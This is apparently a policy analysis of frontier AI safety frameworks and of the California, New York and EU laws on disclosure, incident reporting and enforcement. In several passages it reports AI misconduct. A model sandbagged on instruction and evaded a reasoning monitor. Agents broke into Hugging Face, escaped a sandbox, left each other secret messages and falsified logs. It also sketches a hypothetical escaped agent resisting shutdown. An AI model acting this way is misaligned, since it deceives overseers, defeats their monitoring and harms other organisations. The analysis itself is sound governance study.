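Google DeepMind added a threshold for stealth and situational awareness in April 2026. A model reaches this threshold when it understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight so well that, without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The company then assesses the risk periodically and, if necessary, adds protections such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. The threshold is low enough to apply well before AI can automate research, so it gives a useful early warning.

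Two higher thresholds concern AI research. A model reaches the first when Google DeepMind has used it to speed up AI development, with "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the second when it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. If a model reaches either threshold, the company must write a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a particular use is safe enough. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before the model is released or put to high-risk internal use.

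Under the framework, further development requires adequate security but not a safety case. The framework recommends security levels from a scale by the research organisation RAND, on which higher levels protect against better-resourced thieves. But Google DeepMind may decide that a lower level than recommended is adequate, for instance if its security matches what competitors give similar models.

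Google DeepMind sets lower "alert thresholds" that a model should trigger before it can cross a real threshold unnoticed between full assessments. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, described the update as an improvement but criticised the framework's thin governance section and its reliance on internal judgment. The governance section is a single paragraph and does not name the people who make the decisions.

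### GPT-6 Astra, from test to release

OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, under its Preparedness Framework. The process is an example of how a developer gets from test scores to a decision. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the scores and can ask for deeper tests. It then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide with oversight from a board committee.

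For the biology tests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model's scores with "indicative thresholds", levels that OpenAI treats as a sign that a model may have reached High. Astra scored 56% on a test of 322 questions about fixing failed virology experiments, above the threshold of 31%, which is roughly what a virologist at the 80th percentile scores. It scored 41% on a test of correcting faulty laboratory instructions, below the threshold of 54%.

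A third test, on practical know-how that is rarely written down, had a threshold of 80%. Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly but declined to answer many others fully. OpenAI counted those refusals as correct to avoid mistaking caution for ignorance, which raised the score to 90%, above the threshold. Because Astra had now exceeded the thresholds on three of the four tests, OpenAI took the precaution of classifying it as High, but noted that laboratory studies with people might change that classification.

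OpenAI's framework rates a model's cyber ability as Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical cyber model until the safeguards are specified, as it does for self-improvement.

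In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, the company described what it had done. Both the doubts about Astra and the Hugging Face break-in had prompted these steps:

- It paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold.
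- It required stronger isolation for any work in which a model's code runs, and many Astra training and testing jobs stayed paused until they met the new standard.
- It monitored all of Astra's work with tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, they are expected to stop the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

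On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold. The company released it two days later, with monitoring for outside customers modelled on its internal system.

The framework clearly led OpenAI to make expensive changes because it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, before anyone had proved the danger. But OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it was still working on the update after Astra may have done so. It had to devise the Critical safeguards when the model already existed. It is debatable whether pausing some of the training counts as a "halt", and OpenAI alone judged whether the new safeguards were sufficient.

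The company's practice has since gone beyond its 2025 text. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company trains frontier models without live internet access, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release, and has held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI placed Astra below even the High level for AI self-improvement. An outsider would find that hard to check, because the threshold concerns the model's effect on every researcher in the company, which only OpenAI can observe.

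### Thresholds in words

These frameworks don't just set a score that a model must not exceed. Anthropic's first policy came closer, with tests specified in advance and a safety margin expressed in compute, but Anthropic dropped both in October 2024. It explained that fixed tests can miss new dangers or be triggered too early, that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one, and that the science was not yet good enough to determine how large the margin should be. The Astra results partly support this reasoning. OpenAI thinks two of its four tests for High biological ability may already be too easy to be informative, and is considering retiring them.

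Thresholds defined in words, however, can be hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not fully automate entry-level AI research, the relevant threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage. OpenAI was similarly cautious when it treated Astra as High in biology. When a threshold is vague, the best available approach is probably to act as if a model has crossed it whenever it might have, provided the company is willing to accept the burden.

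Anthropic revised its automated-research threshold again in July, and wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One question was whether it would be met if AI tools greatly sped up research while something else, such as a chip shortage, slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed constant. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the trend might simply continue. That makes sense if the danger is runaway acceleration, but less so if the danger is that people no longer understand research that AI mostly does for them, which could happen at any speed. The other test, full replacement of the research staff, might catch this loss of understanding, but rather late.

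*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* also objects mainly that the threshold would be met too late. It argues that after several months of progress at five times the 2024 rate, about three years' worth would already have accumulated. This threshold is much higher than Anthropic's twofold test. If normal progress were the ninefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example, six months would bring a threefold gain at the normal rate, ninefold at double the rate and 243-fold at five times the rate. OpenAI calls this sign a "lagging indicator", and its other sign, the superhuman research agent, is supposed to come first, but the framework does not say how to recognise such an agent.

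The essay instead proposes a numerical limit: OpenAI should halt when an independent body finds that its models succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two months. Outsiders could verify this much more easily. But somebody would have to build and maintain a set of two-month tasks that resemble AI research, and a model could reach the limit by being good at tasks that matter little for self-improvement. The limit would work better as a trigger for outside review than as the whole basis for the decision, much as Google DeepMind's alert thresholds prompt an internal review.

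Either kind of threshold fails if a model deliberately underperforms. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should then find a way around the deception or assume the highest plausible score. But when OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test and hide it, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody has shown that Astra would do this without being instructed to, but OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably.

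### Safeguards for autonomy

A company that fears its model could help someone make a weapon knows roughly what to build: filters, checks on users, and protection against theft. Those measures are meant to stop people who would misuse the model. A filter on customers' requests does little if the model itself is the source of the danger, and the company's own staff may be giving the model access to everything it would need to cause harm.

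OpenAI lists several arguments a developer could make in this situation: that the model cannot act alone, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that overseers would catch it, or that it cannot reach anything important. The first is the simplest and will be the first to fail as models improve. The others depend on unfinished research, which helps explain why the framework specifies no safeguards for Critical self-improvement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised that gap soon after the text appeared. The instruction to halt until safeguards exist is a reasonable response to ignorance, but when a model reaches the threshold, the company will be under great pressure to declare its new safeguards sufficient.

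Anthropic and Google DeepMind have largely stopped listing safeguards in advance. Anthropic found lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and now asks what a developer would have to argue. Google DeepMind says it may choose specific measures once a model reaches a threshold. This avoids committing a company to measures that turn out to be useless, but it also means that the "then" in the if-then commitment is an argument that the company writes and mostly judges itself. Anthropic also warns that once research is automated, AI systems may be producing much of the analysis in the argument, and a deceptive model could have manipulated it.

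### How much risk is acceptable

None of the three frameworks gives a probability of disaster that the company would accept. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wants to bring the risk to "an acceptable level", and acknowledges that this involves "some level of subjective analysis" and a balance between safety and innovation. Anthropic asks for a strong argument. An executive who would tolerate a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe each year could therefore sign the same framework as one who would tolerate only one in a million.

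Developers can fairly reply that a precise figure would imply more knowledge about the probability of catastrophe than anyone has. Anthropic's Risk Reports are a partial substitute because the company must use them to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk, and to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. Readers can dispute that reasoning, but they still cannot tell beforehand what level of risk would make the company stop.

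The level of risk a developer accepts can also depend on its competitors. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, say publicly what it is doing, and remain more protective than the other company. Google DeepMind likewise considers whether models already on the market offer the same ability with weaker safeguards. This makes some sense for safeguards against helping with weapons, since a filter on one model achieves little if a criminal can use another. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because a second company's badly contained agents do not make the first company's agents safer.

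## Laws that make developers publish safety plans and report incidents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain accidents. The law lets developers choose their own safeguards, but since January 1, 2026, the state has been able to fine them for ignoring their frameworks. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect a year later.

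### The case for disclosure first

Supporters of these laws first point out how little governments know. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so quickly that an early rule may entrench a useless safeguard, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. For example, if a legislature had copied Anthropic's first policy into law in 2023, the law would have required tests that Anthropic dropped a year later.

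The proposed solution is to make developers publish safety plans, hold them to those plans, and collect incident reports until lawmakers know enough to write better rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), on which SB 53 draws, called this approach "trust but verify". Developers have most of the technical expertise, so they design the safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and officials check the developers' claims.

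Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 from a free-market position. It praises the law for not setting fixed technical requirements or requiring approval before release, and says the reports should help lawmakers respond to demonstrated risks. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, had earlier written the much stricter SB 1047. SB 53 is one of the few AI laws that appeal to both free-market advocates and supporters of stricter regulation, partly because it postpones the hardest question, which is how safe AI systems must be.

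### What SB 53 requires

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most duties and all civil penalties apply only to large developers.

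A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the protection of unreleased model weights. It must also explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

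When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

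None of this reporting applies to a model that is used only inside the company. Instead, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

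The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a breach of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports.

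Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for its whistleblower protections. An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a breach of SB 53, but may have less protection when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of that revenue, and for the leading developers it is a much smaller share.

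### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to a very large harm. A single incident must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses of over $1 billion. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of these things:

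- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The weapons provision applies even if a person is in charge throughout. It excludes information that is available in substantially similar form from sources other than this kind of AI model. Repeating a textbook would therefore not count, but helping someone work out why an experiment failed might.

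An AI system cannot form criminal intent, so the test in the clause on unsupervised conduct is what the crime would be if a human had done the same thing. But a criminal who directs a model through every step of an attack on a power grid is supervising it, so the attack seems to fall outside this clause, however many people it kills. The act does not say how much supervision is "meaningful", so it is unclear whether having an employee skim an agent's logs once a day would be enough.

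Evading control does not have to involve a crime. For example, an agent might copy itself to outside servers and keep changing a hospital network's settings after its developer tries to shut it down. A single incident must still cause enough harm to meet the statutory threshold, so thousands of small frauds by escaped agents would not count. Automating AI research matters under SB 53 only if it could lead to one of the three kinds of conduct.

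The separate definition of a critical safety incident covers theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. Deception is the only one of the four that developers must report even if no one has been hurt and nothing has been damaged.

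### How New York's RAISE Act differs

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amended text, from the New York State Senate, copies California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word, but differs in these respects:

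| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
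| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or as the developer reasonably specifies | Every three months, or as the office agrees |
| First public-sector report on incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

The supervising office may turn out to be the most important difference between New York's act and California's SB 53. New York's office can write rules to implement the act and can consider requiring more information, such as follow-up reports after an incident. The only regulations that SB 53 mentions for Cal OES would let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule.

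Large developers must also file a statement with the New York office, naming their major owners and contacts, before they develop, release or operate a frontier model in the state. They must renew it every two years and together pay the office's costs. This is closer to registration than to a licence, because the act does not let the office refuse a company whose models it considers unsafe. New York's act has no whistleblower chapter like California's.

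### What the laws have produced so far

Only California's law has been in force long enough to have a record. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a working portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries. But the submissions are confidential, and the state's first report on incidents, due from January 2027, will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. At a hearing on August 10, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

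The hearing was about OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, the first big test of incident reporting. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES testified that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover incidents disclosed later, in which models from Anthropic and Meta entered other organisations' systems and OpenAI agents hijacked a German website.

California's law excludes deception in a test designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI's test measured hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exclusion when it explains the result partly by saying that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. In late August, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. This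 arguably amounts to deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring, though the state could still decide that it did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, since many minor reports would make the serious ones harder to find. But the case for SB 53 rests on gathering evidence before a catastrophe, and lawmakers need evidence about autonomous attacks on other companies. They have it in this case because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to publish. OpenAI's conditions limited the outside investigators to 18 days of activity and kept them from examining how well the company had responded. Even a mandatory report might not have supplied the missing information, because SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies,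 a "short and plain statement" and whether internal use was involved.

The clearest public allegation of a breach came in February. Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's framework required for a model with High cyber ability. The dispute depends partly on whether the model also met the framework's other condition, the ability to work unsupervised for long periods. Because the framework was published, outsiders could point to a specific commitment that the company may have broken, but they could not settle the question themselves.

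There is no public record of a penalty under SB 53 so far. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In the announcement, his office said that developers have a legal responsibility not to perpetrate or enable cyberattacks, including during testing. The announcement cites two state laws on children's chatbots and toys, but not SB 53. Alabama's attorney general had already issued his own subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), so SB 53 may not be the reason for California's investigation.

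OpenAI had opposed the law, but the incident changed its position. In August it asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also wanted stronger protections against models getting around a developer's internal security. These are duties to take precautions, which SB 53 mostly does not impose.

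### A weak plan, followed exactly

Suppose a developer's framework treats a model as dangerous only once it can design and build a complete weapon without help. The company's own staff test each model once, shortly before release, and the product team decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Researchers who use a model internally are expected to email a manager if it behaves strangely. The company publishes this framework and follows it exactly.

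An analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks, but "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. A company could presumably satisfy the requirement on outside assessors by saying that it uses none.

The attorney general could still act if the framework left out a required subject, or if the company called the risk negligible when its own tests showed otherwise. A safety employee could report a specific and substantial danger even though the company had broken no rule. But SB 53 does not let the attorney general order the company to set a better threshold or hold back the release. New York's office could demand more information, though its act does not set a minimum level of safety either.

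The law may even reward weak plans. A developer that promises to stop training at a precise threshold risks a fine if it continues, while one that promises to "consider appropriate measures" is very hard to catch in a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Those sources might expose a broken promise, but they would not help with a plan so vague that the developer has not broken it.

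Defenders can reply that the company, which could have published nothing before these laws, now has to make its weak plan public. Customers, journalists and legislators can compare the plan with stronger ones, and the company cannot quietly weaken it further. SB 53 also leaves other legal duties in place, so an injured person could use the plan in a negligence suit. If most competitors test more often and bring in outsiders, a court has a better basis for deciding what reasonable care requires.

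This is a good reply when the weakness is visible on paper and there is time to correct it, but it is less convincing when judging the plan requires access to the model or when the first clear sign of failure is a catastrophe. Singer and colleagues accept that California should go further than SB 53 by strengthening outside evaluation, making sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates its own research. Wiener predicted in February that the outside audits missing from SB 53 could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Illinois has since passed a law that requires such audits.

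## Binding duties under a public regulator in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm from those models. A developer that follows its own published safety plan exactly could still break the law if the plan is too weak. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office and can demand documents, test models and impose fines.

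### The case for a regulator

Anthropic weakened its promises in February 2026 because a careful developer that stops alone may fall behind a careless one. A legal duty eases that problem by binding both developers, provided both want to sell in Europe.

A regulator can also examine evidence that outsiders never see. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, nobody outside the company could settle the dispute. An official who can demand the test records or rerun the test has a much better chance of settling such a dispute.

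Binding rules can entrench a safeguard that turns out to be useless, which is the main worry behind California's lighter approach. To address this, the EU states the duties in general terms and leaves the detail to a code of practice, which experts can revise without a new statute. But somebody then has to decide what a general duty requires in a particular case, so the approach depends heavily on the competence of the AI Office.

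### How general-purpose models entered the act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law about uses of AI. Its *AI Act* overview still describes the act as rules for "specific uses of AI". The act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict rules for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications. This design had no obvious place for a model without a particular use, and the original proposal had no chapter on such models.

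ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the EU's legislators were still working out their positions on the AI Act. According to European Sources Online, they agreed on it in December 2023 and published it in July 2024, with a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

Member states and the Commission share enforcement of the act (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*), but the Commission handles general-purpose models itself. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus has since delayed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models still began on schedule.

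### Which models count, and what their developers must do

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Critics dispute whether compute is a good criterion, but the Commission can change the threshold and add other benchmarks without new legislation.

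Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model passes the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. Since developers plan large training runs in advance, the duty to notify can arise before training ends. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, for instance because most of the compute went into teaching it to handle speech in hundreds of languages and tests showed no dangerous abilities. The developer has to prove this, and if the Commission is not convinced, the model stays in the group.

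The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

All developers of general-purpose models have some duties under Article 53. They must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers escape the first two duties unless their model has systemic risk. For models with systemic risk, Article 55, as set out in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, adds four more:

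- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

### Documents, tests and fines

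Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If that is insufficient, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92 and bring in independent experts. Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it. The act calls these steps "requests", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine.

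The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, 3% would be more than €9 billion, as Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

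A Commission regulation that took effect on August 10, 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), sets out how officials can test AI models. They can ask for access to a model's weights and the infrastructure that runs it, and to inspect and alter the system's internal state while using it. They can have every level of access that the developer's own staff have. They can also tell the developer to switch off any logging of the testers' activity. Otherwise, a company could use the logs to learn which questions the regulator asks and prepare its next model for them.

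Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Anthropic had no comparable procedure when the US government restricted its models in June 2026.

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mostly with documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. Oddly, it does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. To demand a particular safeguard, the Commission apparently first needs an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can still fine a developer for breaching Article 55, but a fine does not require the developer to adopt specific measures.

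### What the code of practice adds

Independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, and the AI Office published the final version in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk and turns the four duties in Article 55 into a procedure.

The developer first lists the systemic risks its model could pose, drawing on past incidents and on what similar models have done. It writes scenarios for how each risk could cause harm. It must also assess a fixed list of risks, whatever else it finds.

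The developer must then define what level of risk it will accept. For each risk on the fixed list, it must set measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. It must outline the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when a future model will pass the highest tier reached so far. It also needs a safety margin, because tests may underestimate what a model can do and users may get around its safeguards. These requirements should make it less likely that a developer scrambles for safeguards late, as OpenAI did over GPT-6 Astra.

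Signatories of the code promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. This appears stricter than Anthropic's own policy, which requires a delay in only two competitive situations, yet Anthropic signed the code. The two are compatible mainly because each company writes its own definition of "acceptable", which it must justify to the AI Office. Neither the code nor the companies' frameworks set a maximum probability of disaster.

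During development, the company runs quick tests at points it has chosen beforehand, such as after a certain amount of training compute. Before release, it must complete a full assessment that includes open-ended testing for behaviour nobody predicted. It must use independent outside evaluators for this assessment or explain which exception applies. After release, the company must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It cannot normally make them hold back their findings for more than 30 business days.

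The company records the results in a Model Report, along with why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can judge whether the company has scored the answers sensibly. Companies must update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions.

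But the company can release the model on the day it submits the Model Report, without waiting for permission. If the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full version up to 15 business days later.

The code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. They run from the day the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough:

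| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

Unresolved incidents need an update every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved, and it must analyse the root cause and include the inputs that led to the model's behaviour. This would give officials far more information than the "short and plain statement" California requires.

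### Loss of control as a named risk

Loss of control is on the code's fixed list, so a signatory has to set measurable tiers for it. It cannot decide, as OpenAI did in its 2025 framework, that its understanding of autonomy is too immature for thresholds. A developer might define the first tier as a model completing day-long tasks without help, the second as evading basic monitoring in a test, and the third as copying itself to outside servers and continuing to run there. The developer would then have to say what protections each tier requires.

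Several other provisions deal with ways a model could escape control. The code's definition of deception includes a model detecting a test and deliberately doing badly. Developers must tell the AI Office about changes that affect whether safeguards still work, such as a model's written reasoning becoming hard to follow. The five-day deadline applies whether a person steals a model's weights or the model copies them out itself. It would plausibly also cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which fell below California's reporting threshold.

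The code addresses AI research automation mostly through the Model Report. A developer must describe how it has used the model to build, oversee or test other models, and how it plans to use AI to develop the model further over the next six months. Regulators would otherwise have little way to learn this.

The tiers mean little unless someone can measure these abilities. The European Commission describes its regulatory thinking on AI agents as "only preliminary" and has sought outside contractors to help evaluate agents' safety and security.

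### Who signed the code

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

Meta still has to obey the act. A developer that does not sign the code must show the Commission that it meets the same duties by other adequate means. Christoph notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, non-signatories should expect more information requests and supply more detail. The Commission must consider a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine.

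The research centre CSET appears to overstate the benefit of signing the code by describing it as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a signatory complies. The act reserves that presumption for formal European technical standards, and the code includes a warning that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. In between, the AI Office held technical discussions with companies, which it planned to continue. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these discussions a "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

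The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions "AI acting outside human control" among the risks that the rules address. It also announces a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model and suspect its developer of breaking the rules. California's attorney general also depends heavily on tips, but has no statutory power to test the model after receiving one.

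The first formal requests for information came within the month, on August 24 according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Mondaq gives August 29, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, so August 24 is almost certainly right. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. On September 1 the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies but did not name them, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

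Mondaq describes two sets of questions. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal discussions. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but a developer that ignores one or gives a misleading answer risks the full 3% fine.

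By early December the requests had not led to any publicly known fine, formal proceeding or compulsory test of a model. That is not surprising after little more than three months, and the companies' answers are confidential. So nobody can yet say whether the Commission will use its stronger powers, or whether the threat of them has made any model safer.

### Staff and speed

The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A Commission official gave Soares slightly different figures, with 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, out of 145 in the whole office. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus has given the office more to do, including supervising AI systems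 whose developer also made the underlying model.

The office does not have to do everything itself, because developers pay for most of the testing and it can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for firm enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That is sensible advice, and 36 people could probably read the reports of half a dozen companies closely. Repeating the companies' tests would be harder, particularly as few outside experts are qualified to do it.

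Speed is a harder problem. The act became law in 2024, but the Commission had to wait two years before it could fine the developer of a general-purpose model. Developers revise their own safety policies much faster. The Commission's cases also take time, even when it opens them promptly. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months but imposed no fines in the first year.

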